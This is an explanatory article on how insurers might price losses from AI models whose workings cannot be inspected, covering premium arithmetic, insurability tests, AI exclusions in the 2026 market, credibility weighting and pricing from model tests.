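# How insurers could price losses caused by AI models that nobody can inspect

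## How insurance is priced and what an opaque model takes away

In an insurance contract, the buyer pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for a specified kind of loss if it happens within the policy period, usually a year. Businesses insure against fire, injuries to customers, professional mistakes and computer attacks. Many now also want insurance for losses that artificial intelligence causes, for example when a chatbot promises a refund the company never offered or a hiring tool unlawfully rejects applicants.

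Many of these products run on a foundation model, a large general model that many different applications are built on. The company that makes or serves the model is the provider. The business that uses it in its products or work is the deployer, and usually buys the insurance. Neither the provider, the deployer nor the insurer can read the model's inner workings well enough to predict when it will fail. Such a model is opaque, so anyone, including an insurer setting a price, has to judge its risk by its behaviour. Insurers also have to worry that a single model used by thousands of their customers could fail for all of them at once.

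### What goes into a premium

An insurer starts with frequency, the number of claims it expects from a policy in a year, and severity, the average cost of a claim. Multiplying them gives the expected loss. The insurer then adds a loading for the expense of selling policies and handling claims, for the chance that its estimates are wrong, and for capital, the money it holds so that it can still pay claims in a very bad year.

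premium = (frequency × severity) + expenses + margin for uncertainty + cost of capital

Suppose a deployer uses a language model to answer customers' questions. The figures here and in all later worked examples are fictional. Each year there is a 2% chance that a wrong answer leads to a claim, and a claim costs $50,000. The expected annual loss is 0.02 × $50,000, or $1,000.

Nobody would sell that one policy for $1,000, because the insurer will pay either nothing or $50,000. The standard deviation, the usual measure of this spread, is $7,000. Selling many such policies makes the average cost per policy more predictable. If the claims are independent, so that one customer's claim makes another's no more likely, the standard deviation of that average is $7,000 divided by the square root of the number of policies. It falls to $700 with 100 policies and $70 with 10,000, at which point the insurer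 can be fairly confident that the average will be close to $1,000.

The capital needed per policy also shrinks as the insurer sells more policies. Suppose the insurer wants enough money to pay claims three standard deviations above the expected total, and its investors want a return of 10% a year on that money. With 100 policies, it must hold $2,100 per policy, which adds $210 to each premium. With 10,000 policies, it must hold $210 per policy, which adds $21. This effect is most of what makes insurance affordable, but it depends on losses being independent, and they may not be when policyholders share a model.

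It also depends on knowing the 2%. Suppose the insurer thinks the true rate is either 1% or 3% and has no idea which. Its best guess is still 2%, but the average cost per policy will be about $500 or about $1,500. Selling more policies doesn't narrow that gap, because they all share the same error. The margin for uncertainty covers this kind of error, and it accounts for much of what an opaque model adds to the premium, even before the insurer considers catastrophes.

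Insurers buy insurance too, from reinsurers. The company with 10,000 policies expects to pay about $10 million a year and might pay a reinsurer to cover any claims above $12 million in a year. The reinsurer pools the risks of many insurers in different places and trades, so it needs losses to be independent of one another just as much as the insurers do.

Buyers' behavior can also make the insurer's estimate wrong. Suppose half the deployers check their model's answers carefully and have a 1% chance of a claim, while the other half don't and have a 3% chance. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it must charge both $1,000 before loadings, although the careful deployers expect to lose only $500. If half of the careful deployers drop out, the expected loss among the remaining buyers rises to about $1,170. The insurer then has to raise its price, and more of the careful deployers leave, a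 process called adverse selection. Moral hazard occurs when buyers take less care because they are insured. For example, a deployer that had an employee read each answer before it went out might move that employee to other work once the insurer pays for mistakes. Insurers usually limit moral hazard by making the buyer bear part of every loss.

When sellers cannot verify what buyers know, cover shrinks or disappears. Economists worked out this theory in the 1970s, and *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies it to AI. Survey data show some sign of the problem. For *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurance industry's think tank, the Geneva Association, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) polled 600 people who decide or influence their firms' insurance purchases. Firms that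 used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) more often, or had already suffered a severe failure with it, were keener on insurance. The report treats this as potential adverse selection. But adverse selection comes only from risk that the insurer cannot observe, so heavy use is a weak example, because an insurer can ask how much a customer uses a model and charge accordingly.

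Insurers currently know little about how their customers use AI. CSIS quotes a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, whose organisers conceded that most answers were based on opinion because insurers collect little data on this. The missing information is about the customer, so an insurer could learn which model a policyholder runs, and whether a person checks the output, without any progress in the science of neural networks.

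### Three meanings of "opaque"

People who call AI too opaque to insure may mean that nobody can see how it works, that nobody has recorded the outcomes, or that the process keeps changing. These conditions are easy to confuse because they often occur together in AI, but in older kinds of insurance they can occur separately.

Life insurers can price policies well while knowing little about what will cause any individual customer's death. No actuary can say which of a thousand 52-year-olds will die next year, or trace the events in the body that will kill them. The insurer uses a mortality table, which gives the share of people of each age who died within a year, based on a very large number of recorded deaths. Death rates change slowly enough for the insurer to adjust.

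A human driver is a closer match to a language model. A motor insurer cannot inspect a driver's brain to find the lapse of attention that will cause a crash. It does have the driver's age, past claims and annual mileage, as well as the claims of many similar drivers. It can also expect the driver to change little over the year.

A new rocket is the opposite case. Its engineers chose every valve and can calculate the load on every joint, so an insurer asked to cover the first launch knows far more about how the rocket works than it will ever know about a driver's brain. The insurer would still find the launch much harder to price than the driver, because the rocket has never flown.

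Suppose a deployer buys cover for a language model in January, and the provider replaces the model with a new version in May and adjusts it again in September. Nobody can read the mechanism of any of these versions. Few outcomes are on record, and those from January to April come from a model that is no longer running. In a contribution to the Geneva Association report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes that changing models make it hard to choose when to underwrite, and that information about incidents tends to stay inside the companies that had them.

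Insurers don't always need to understand a mechanism to price its losses, as life and motor insurance show, and understanding it isn't always enough, as the rocket shows. Frank Schmid, chief technology officer of the reinsurer Gen Re, argues similarly in the same report that although we do not understand the inner workings of these systems, we can still validate an application by how well it predicts. Jia and colleagues also judge older, narrow AI fairly insurable because it does a defined task within defined limits. Many narrow systems are also neural networks that nobody can read.

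The comparison with drivers may be too generous to language models. People have been making the same mistakes at the wheel for a century, whereas a language model may fail in a way that has no precedent. The problem here is a missing record, which time or testing might provide.

A better objection is that a readable mechanism can substitute for a record. Rocket engineers who replace a valve can calculate how the change affects the rest of the machine, so some of the old evidence still applies. But when a provider retrains a model, nobody can work out from the altered numbers inside it which answers have got worse. Each update may therefore make some of the record obsolete, and the insurer cannot tell how much. Jia and colleagues point out that unreadability also makes errors hard to trace and lawsuits hard to defend after a loss. Unreadability alone does not prevent pricing, but it makes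 cover considerably more expensive when records are missing or the model changes often.

Researchers can read more of a model's mechanism than they used to. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons, the small computing units of a network, can be understood one at a time. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

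An insurer with a complete list of these jobs would still be a long way from a premium. The frequency of claims for the customer-service model is a product of several quantities:

claims per year = questions per year × chance of a wrong answer × chance that a wrong answer costs someone money × chance that the deployer has to pay

If there are 100,000 questions, the error rate is 1%, one in 500 errors is costly and one in 100 costly errors leads to a successful claim, the result is 0.02, the 2% in the earlier example. Knowing that some neuron responds to refund policies is relevant only to the error rate, and even then an insurer can't tell from it how often the whole network gets refunds wrong. The other terms depend on customers, staff and courts, which are all outside the model.

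### The test of insurability

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether private insurance can carry a risk at all. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published it in 1982. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, boil it down to six conditions:

1. Losses happen by chance.
2. The insurer can assess their probability and size.
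3. Losses are independent of one another, so that pooling works.
4. The largest possible loss has a bound.
5. There is a premium that both the buyer and the insurer can accept.
6. The loss does not come from intentional acts or moral hazard.

(Leung and colleagues count eight criteria in Berliner's original. Jia and colleagues count nine, with legal permissibility as an item of its own.)

Everyday AI failures do fairly well on this test. Leung and colleagues find that hallucination, where a model confidently outputs something false, meets all six conditions, as does model drift, the loss of accuracy as the world moves away from the data the model learned from. Bias passes with reservations about assessment, independence and price. The failure of a foundation model that many policyholders share does much worse, mainly because the losses would occur together. Some of the favorable results are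 questionable. One reason the paper gives for calling these risks priceable is that several insurers already quote prices for them, but this shows only that insurers are willing to sell the cover, not that they have priced it correctly.

In the Geneva Association report, Jia and colleagues are more pessimistic. They apply the nine criteria to generative AI as a whole and find the most serious problems in the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information gap between buyer and insurer. They expect claims to become frequent enough for estimation in the medium term. They acknowledge that their grading is subjective, and they disagree with Leung and colleagues partly because the two papers grade different risks. The report covers everything from a wrong opening time to a wrong diagnosis, while Leung and colleagues grade the much smaller risk of hallucination at one deployer, under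 a policy with a limit.

An average loss is a poor basis for a premium when it combines different perils. CSIS lists a loss of 812 Canadian dollars over Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that criminals took from the engineering firm Arup with a deepfake of its executives, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. It attributes them all to the same kind of failure and concludes that a premium in such a line of insurance is a guess. But Arup was the victim of a fraud in which somebody else used AI, and the Anthropic settlement concerned copyright, so neither involved a deployer's model misinforming anybody. A fire insurer would also get a useless average if it combined kitchen fires with refinery explosions. Sorting claims by type should narrow the range of losses a good deal, although there are few claims to sort.

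### The market at the end of 2026

Demand looks strong in a Geneva Association survey, which covered 100 firms in each of six countries in February 2025. More than 90% of the firms wanted insurance for generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. Among the smallest firms, those with fewer than 50 employees, under 40% said they would pay that much. Cybersecurity was the most common worry, ahead of liability to customers and suppliers. All the respondents already used generative AI and bought insurance, so they were more likely than other firms to want this cover, and their answers didn't commit them to buying it. Nobody knows whether an extra 10% would cover the expected loss.

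More than 60% of the medium-sized and larger firms also believed that their current insurance covered generative AI. Quite a few may have been right, because a general liability policy pays when a business injures someone or damages their property, and if the wording doesn't mention AI, an injury that AI helped to cause may be covered like any other. Insurers call this silent AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers discovered that ordinary policies were paying for hacking losses they had never priced. Leung and colleagues think silent AI is harder to sort out, because it is often unclear whether AI caused the loss, was the tool, was the faulty product or was only in the background.

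Silent cover is bad for pricing in two ways. First, the insurer has charged nothing for the risk. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re as saying in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price it. Second, insurers may record an AI claim as a cyber or liability loss, in which case it is missing from the AI loss data that could support a future price. The insurer Allianz Commercial made this complaint in November, according to *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026). CSIS also cites a July report that put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, systems that take actions on their own, in unpriced silent cover. The report's lead publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance and has an interest in the number being large.

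Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, released three optional exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of them. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage from cover for products and completed work. "Arising out of" is a loose phrase, and *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a company that uses AI to investigate workplace accidents. If an AI output contributes to a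 worker's injury, the insurer might refuse a claim under the company's general liability policy.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an exclusion that, according to CSIS, applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A plaintiff's unproven allegation might therefore be enough to remove the cover.

The spread of these exclusions is less certain than some headlines imply. A review of state filings counted 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026, and Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, adds that no admitted product, meaning one sold by a state-licensed insurer, replaces the lost cover. The review counted filthe records rather than policies. State regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests by April, according to press reports that CSIS cites. Approval allows an insurer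 to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use its own. An attorney whom Jergler interviewed expects adoption to follow soon. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

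Other companies sell cover for some of the excluded losses, so the exclusions don't prove that these losses are uninsurable. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered aiSure, which pays out when a model misses an agreed level of accuracy. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers in the Lloyd's market, covers hallucinations and other model errors up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Testudo opened in January 2026, and in June the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines. These limits are small compared with the largest lawsuits, but they would be ample for many ordinary deployers.

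AXA XL has sold an addition to its cyber policy since October 2024. CSIS reports that it covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that only use an outside service such as ChatGPT. A company's own model is no easier to read than ChatGPT, but the company can show the insurer where the training data came from and how it validated the model, and it decides when the model changes. The policy's scope is consistent with records and stability mattering more to pricing than a readable mechanism does.

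Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market. They listed 55 AI threats and 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six older lines such as cyber and directors' liability, and six exclusions. Three people independently coded all 1,430 pairs of threat and item, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Position on the threat | Combinations | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative: public material claims to cover it | 243 | 17.0% |
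| Silent: cover would depend on contested wording | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% |

Of the combinations where there was any position, 52.7% were affirmative. The coding records what insurers say in public, so this figure does not show that half of all AI risk is covered. A product page that names "hallucination" counts as covering it whatever the contract's terms, which is why Leung and colleagues call their affirmative count an upper bound. The proportions also depend on the choice of columns. More than half of the columns are products that exist to cover AI, and each column counts equally, whether it represents a start-up or a form that any American insurer can adopt. The Verisk exclusions get only three excluded cells because the coders kept to threats that the published wording directly captures.

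CSIS describes a table, adapted by the Geneva Association from the broker Aon, that sets 14 AI risks against eight conventional lines of business insurance. Of its 112 cells, 13 mark cover as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. The results differ greatly from the previous table's because the columns are different, but the two tables are compatible. A business that relies on conventional policies has little explicit protection, though it can find specialist offers for many of the same risks.

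In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues matched the threats in their study to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found little relation between what insurers offer to cover and the incidents recorded. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent threat in recent incidents. Drift is a gradual decline that rarely makes the news, so the lack of recorded incidents may reflect underreporting more than low risk. Incident reports are also not insurance claims, and insurers have not published a claims history for any of the AI products in the study.

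## Pricing when there are almost no claims

An insurer with no claims of its own usually starts from other people's claims data. For AI, the nearest public substitutes are databases of incidents and lawsuits, which hold thousands of entries but very few of the numbers needed to calculate a premium.

### What incident databases can supply

Two of the best-known collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the database held 1,460 incidents, and the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit incidents they have read about in the news. An entry needs only an alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played some part.

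Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined incidents and lawsuits for a September 2026 report on whether AI is insurable. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that 599 of the 713 generative AI incidents (84%) involved misinformation and deepfakes. Of the 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits of all other kinds, including any in which a chatbot misinformed a customer. Businesses that only deploy AI buy most of the insurance, but they barely appear in these data, as Sellers (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*.

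Even the number of lawsuits is uncertain. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re cites more than 700 American suits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, nearly three times the number in the database RAND used.

A claim rate is the number of claims divided by policy-years, where one policy-year is one policy in force for one year. An incident database counts incidents rather than claims, and it has no denominator. Suppose 400,000 businesses run chatbots, and newspapers report 40 cases in a year of one giving a costly wrong answer. The true number of cases is 400 (0.1 per 100 businesses) if newspapers report one case in ten, and 40,000 (10 per 100) if they report one in a thousand. Nobody knows which is closer, and the insurer would still have to guess how many cases led to a payment and how large the payments were.

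Without data on how much AI is used, insurers also can't tell from a rise in incidents whether the risk per use is growing. *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) describes research by the broker WTW, which found that AI-related incidents rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If use doubled every year over the same period, incidents per use fell by a quarter each year.

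Data on costs are missing too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the American securities regulator. It could not determine whether an undisclosed incident had cost the company nothing or had a cost that the company didn't report. The study also warns that press-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Lawsuits can reveal costs, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that many settle out of court and others take months or years to finish.

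*Coverage Without Casualties?*, the companion paper that matched 3,054 incidents to the AI insurance on the market, has the same limits, so it can't show whether any of this insurance is priced too low or too high.

Incident records are more useful for identifying what kinds of loss to expect. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to price insurance for AI agents, checked its list of loss types against 10,037 public cyber incidents. All but one of the incidents fitted at least one type. The paper does not derive a claim rate for AI agents from these records, and uses the published costs only to check the scale and ranking of losses.

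Insurers' own claims would be much better evidence. Munich Re should have some, since it insured its first model, an anti-fraud system, in 2018, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page. But calculating a rate requires matching data on policies, claims and payments, and if any insurer has published that for AI cover, it has not visibly influenced the debate. American insurers often have to justify their prices in state filings, but these are little help so far. Hinton reports that RAND found no standalone AI policy filed in the admitted market.

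### Blending a guess with thin experience

Actuaries have a standard method for this situation, called credibility weighting. The insurer starts with a prior, which is its estimate before it has any experience, and decides how many policy-years of evidence that estimate is worth. It then takes a weighted average of the prior and what actually happened:

estimate = Z × observed claim rate + (1 − Z) × prior claim rate

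Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of policy-years observed, and k is the number of policy-years the prior counts for. Z is the credibility of the insurer's own experience. It is 0 when there is no data and approaches 1 as n grows.

For the customer-service model, the prior is 2 claims per 100 policy-years, given the weight of 500 policy-years of data. If the insurer sells 100 policies and goes a year without a claim, Z is 100/600, or one sixth, and the estimate falls by a sixth to 1.67 claims per 100 policy-years. A larger reduction would not be justified, because if the true rate is 2%, a group of 100 policies will still have a claim-free year about 13% of the time.

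The result depends heavily on the prior. This table shows what several fictional insurers would estimate after the same claim-free year, assuming each claim costs $50,000.

| Prior claims per 100 policy-years | Policy-years the prior is worth | Estimate after 100 claim-free policy-years | Expected annual loss per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.67 | $333 |
| 2 | 500 | 1.67 | $833 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1.96 | $980 |
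| 0.5 | 500 | 0.42 | $208 |
| 5 | 500 | 4.17 | $2,083 |

The last two insurers' estimates differed by a factor of ten before the year began, and they still do. With far more data, they would move closer together. After 10,000 policy-years with 100 claims, they would be 0.98 and 1.19 claims per 100 policy-years. An old American rule of thumb gives full weight to an insurer's own claim frequency only at 1,082 claims, when the count has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of its expected value. At 2 claims per 100 policy-years, that takes about 54,000 policy-years.

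The choice of k reflects how sure the insurer is of its prior. In the usual mathematical model, a prior of 2 per 100 that is worth 500 policy-years implies 95% confidence that the true rate lies between about 1 and 3.4 per 100. If the prior is worth only 50 policy-years, the range is 0.05 to 7.4. The second range seems more realistic for a product that has existed for two years, and the weaker prior also lets the insurer learn faster from its own claims.

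If the provider replaced the model after those 100 policy-years, the insurer might count each of them as half a policy-year, though that weight would be another guess. The estimate would then fall only to 1.82. A year without claims provides no information about severity, so the $50,000 stays at its prior value.

### Where the prior comes from

The most natural starting point is the record of the people who used to do the model's work. Insurers have decades of claims against accountants, lawyers and other professionals, and a deployer may know how often its staff used to give wrong answers. If the model makes half as many mistakes, halving the old claim rate is right only if each mistake is as likely as before to lead to a claim. It may be more likely, because a model may give the same wrong refund terms to everyone who asks, while a tired employee gives them to one customer. A thousand small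 losses with one cause are much more attractive to a lawyer than a thousand unrelated ones.

Other lines of insurance can supply priors for particular perils. In September 2026 AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM set out four AI loss scenarios. Plausible starting points are crime claims for a payment fraud using a deepfake, cyber claims for a data breach, professional liability claims for a defective output that harms a third party, and business interruption claims for an outage at a major AI provider. AXA XL's report doesn't itself match the scenarios to policies, as Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*. Cyber claims are a poor guide to the defective output, because most of them begin with an attacker or a breakdown. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, stresses that an AI system can cause harm while working exactly as designed, with no malicious actor.

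When no loss record is similar enough to use, insurers can ask experts for estimates. If this is done carefully, each expert separately gives a low, a middle and a high estimate before any discussion. The organizers also ask questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true answer about as often as they should. This reveals overconfidence on the test questions, but an expert who does well on them may still be overconfident about AI.

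The price also depends on how the insurer combines the experts' answers. Suppose three equally trusted experts put the claim rate at 0.5, 2 and 8 per 100. The middle answer is 2, and so is the geometric mean, which people often use for estimates that differ by large factors. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected rate is the ordinary average, 3.5. With an average claim of $50,000, an insurer that uses 2 will charge $1,000 before loadings for a risk with an expected cost of $1,750.

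Scenarios are useful for pricing losses that have never been recorded. The insurer describes an event, counts the policies it would hit, estimates the cost and assigns a probability. CyberCube sorts possible AI events into six families for this purpose. RAND's list of events includes what it calls a legal shock, a ruling or enforcement action that makes a widespread practice grounds for claims against many companies at once. Past claims data would not show that risk, because the practice cost nobody anything before the ruling. The first three steps are mostly arithmetic about contracts and customers, which insurers do well, but the premium is also proportional to the probability, which is usually the least reliable number.

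### Charging extra for not knowing

Insurers tend to charge more when they don't trust a probability. Robin Hogarth, Howard Kunreuther and Jacqueline Meszaros studied this in the 1980s and 1990s by giving insurance professionals hypothetical risks to price. They call a probability ambiguous when it is itself uncertain, for instance because experts disagree about it.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) asked participants, including professional actuaries, to price insurance both as sellers and as buyers. When losses were improbable, both sides set higher prices if the probability was ambiguous, and the increase was larger for sellers. The effect weakened as losses became more probable. Their *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992) found that actuaries wanted to charge more when losses were correlated, with one defect affecting every insured unit, than when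 units failed independently.

Kunreuther, Meszaros, Hogarth and Spranca surveyed underwriters, the people who accept and price individual risks, for *Ambiguity and Underwriter Decision Processes* (1995). They mailed questionnaires to 896 underwriters at 190 American insurers, and 171 replied, from 43 companies. The underwriters gave a pure premium, the part of the price that covers claims but not expenses or profit. The table shows the average premium as a multiple of what underwriters asked when both the probability and the loss were well specified.

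| Risk | Ambiguous probability | Uncertain loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed ("neutral") risk | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Earthquake | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Leaking underground storage tank | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Ambiguity about the probability alone added 20% to 50%, and ambiguity about everything added as much as 80%. These sizes are rough, because fewer than one in five underwriters replied, each row rests on only 23 to 32 answers, and no money was at stake. But ambiguity raised the price in every cell.

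Prudence justifies only a small part of the underwriters' surcharges. The earlier insurer that could not tell whether the claim rate was 1% or 3% still has an expected loss of $1,000 per policy, so the legitimate reason to charge more is the extra capital it needs. If it has 10,000 policies and the rate turns out to be 3%, claims will average $15 million instead of $10 million. With the same safety margin and 10% return as before, it needs about $756 of capital per policy, which costs $76 a year, compared with $210 and $21 when the rate was known. The ambiguity therefore justifies charging an extra $55 per policy, or about 5% of the expected loss.

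An insurer that knows less can justify a much larger surcharge. Suppose its prior of 2 claims per 100 policy-years carries the weight of only 50 policy-years of data. The true rate then has a 1-in-200 chance of being above 10.6 per 100. Capital to cover that possibility is about $4,300 per policy and costs $430 a year, a surcharge of 43% of the expected loss. After 100 claim-free policy-years, the expected loss falls to $333 and the capital cost to about $143. A surcharge of around half the expected loss can therefore be reasonable for a new AI product if it shrinks quickly in dollars as evidence comes in, but one that stays the same through several years without claims looks more like bias.

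The underwriters in the survey were also pricing only the claims. If they raise that figure to allow for uncertainty, and the finance department later adds a capital charge for the same uncertainty, the buyer pays for it twice.

Competition gives insurers another rational reason for caution. Suppose three insurers each charge what they estimate the expected loss to be, $500, $1,000 and $1,500, and the middle estimate is right. Buyers will go to the cheapest insurer, which will lose $500 a policy before expenses. An insurer that knows it wins business mostly when it has guessed too low should raise all its quotes a little, but many don't. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for AIUC, includes underpricing to capture market share among the failures that critics of insurers have documented. New entrants trying to establish themselves in AI cover face the same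 temptation, so a low quote is weak evidence that the risk is low.

A surcharge that is reasonable for the insurer may be more than the buyer will pay. If a deployer would pay up to $1,300 to insure against an expected loss of $1,000, a price of $1,200 leaves both sides better off, but the deployer won't buy at $1,500. The higher price can also cause adverse selection, where the deployers who still buy are mostly those with higher expected losses. And the insurer gets no claims data from policies it doesn't sell, so the ambiguity, and the surcharge for it, can last for years.

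According to Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, Munich Re's aiSure had few buyers after its launch in 2018, but business later picked up enough for the company to form a dedicated team in 2021. Few businesses relied on AI in 2018, so price may not have been the reason for the slow start. Budgets seem to matter now. Snape (2026), in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*, reports that Neil Kessler, who runs the wholesale broker CRC Specialty, thinks businesses recognize the exposure but expects a harder conversation about how much they could lose and what they can spend.

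### Selling less cover instead

Insurers can also keep the price down by covering less, most simply by setting a low limit. Suppose nine in ten claims against the customer-service deployer cost $20,000 and one in ten costs $320,000, which gives the usual average of $50,000. With a limit of $100,000, the average payment drops to $28,000 and the expected annual loss to $560.

The limit helps even more when the insurer is unsure how much large claims will cost. If they turn out to cost $3.2 million each, the expected loss is $6,760 on an unlimited policy but still $560 on the limited one. The insurer therefore no longer needs to know the cost of a large claim, which was the number it was least able to estimate. The buyer still bears the losses above the limit, which could ruin it.

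A deductible is the first part of each loss, which the buyer pays. If the buyer pays the first $10,000 of every claim, the insurer's expected loss falls again, to $360. Deductibles save the insurer the expense of handling small claims. But the insurer also doesn't see losses below the threshold, and small losses are the ones frequent enough to learn from.

Short policy terms limit how long a wrong price can last. Professional and cyber policies usually pay only for claims brought during the policy year. If lawsuits over AI advice start to multiply, the insurer can raise the price or stop offering cover before most of them arrive. This protects the insurer from a bad estimate by shifting the risk of a sudden price increase to the deployer.

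The AI cover on sale uses narrow definitions as well. QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act only up to 2.5% of the policy limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, so a company with a $10 million policy would get at most $250,000. Chubb covers certain AI incidents but excludes any event that could cause widespread ones. In 2024 Coalition added cover for AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes. Hinton notes that this is narrower than general cover for faulty outputs. In November 2026 Cowbell announced a separate liability policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Claims under a policy limited to one kind of deployment should at least be comparable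 with one another.

These restrictions are a reasonable way to start, because a small policy that pays claims gives an insurer experience on which to base a larger one. But they don't help a buyer whose main worry is a very large loss. Econofact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for the lawsuits it faced, and says some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

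### How cyber insurance began

Cyber insurers had similarly few claims to guide their pricing when they began selling policies in the late 1990s. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon, Kuehn and Jones, 2019) examined the policies and pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers admitted that they had little data. They borrowed rates from other lines of insurance, looked at competitors' prices or relied on their underwriters' judgment. The customer's revenue or assets usually affected the price more than its security did.

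The cyber insurance market grew anyway. CSIS says it took roughly 20 years to mature and criticizes it for never developing a way to verify customers' security. This growth is in tension with CSIS's argument that the information gap is the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. Cyber insurers evidently built a business without closing that gap, by starting with crude priors and correcting them as claims came in.

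The corrections could be painful, though. Cyber insurers had many years of claims experience when ransomware attacks surged around 2020, but much of it came from data breaches and didn't prepare them for criminals who shut down a company's computers and demanded payment. American cyber premiums more than doubled at many renewals in late 2021. Insurers also cut their limits and began to insist on precautions such as multi-factor login, which few had required while claims were low.

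## Pricing from tests of the model

Before selling the first policy, an insurer can give a model thousands of questions and count the wrong answers. The insurer then has a failure rate without having to wait for the model to cause losses, and can combine that rate with separate estimates of how often a failure leads to a claim and how much the claim costs.

### From test results to an expected loss

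The insurer must first decide which task to test and what counts as a failure. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a white paper on how the reinsurer would cover such models, recommends testing one specified task at a time, because a model that excels at one job may do badly at another. It also recommends that developers restrict what users can enter, for example by limiting the topics, and define false information very clearly. Two graders could usually agree on whether an answer contradicts the company's written refund policy, whereas "a bad answer" is too vague to use as a definition.

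The test questions should also resemble the ones the model will get in use. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw them at random from the deployer's records of customers' questions.

Suppose the insurer draws 3,000 questions and the model answers all of them correctly. The failure rate may still be above zero. A model that failed once in 1,000 questions would get through 3,000 without a mistake about 5% of the time, so the insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. A shortcut works for any large number of clean tests:

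95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / number of clean tests

If customers ask a million questions a year, this bound allows 1,000 failures. If one failure in 100 leads to a claim of $5,000, the bound on the expected annual loss is:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × $5,000 = $50,000

An insurer that charged $50,000 would be assuming a failure rate close to the highest rate consistent with the test results. If it considered every failure rate equally likely before the tests, it would now expect one failure in about 3,000 questions and a loss of about $17,000. The other $33,000 is a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the insurer runs more tests.

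The same calculation works when the model makes some mistakes:

| Failures in 3,000 tests | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound | Expected loss at the observed rate | Expected loss at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% | $0 | $50,000 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | $50,000 | $129,000 |
| 30 | 1.00% | 1.35% | $500,000 | $677,000 |

The bound is 2.6 times the observed rate with three failures, but only 1.35 times with 30. The worst model in the table is the most expensive to insure, but the insurer can price it with the most confidence. Test-based pricing therefore works best for frequent, cheap errors, which are the losses that Munich Re's product suits, according to its *aiSure™* page.

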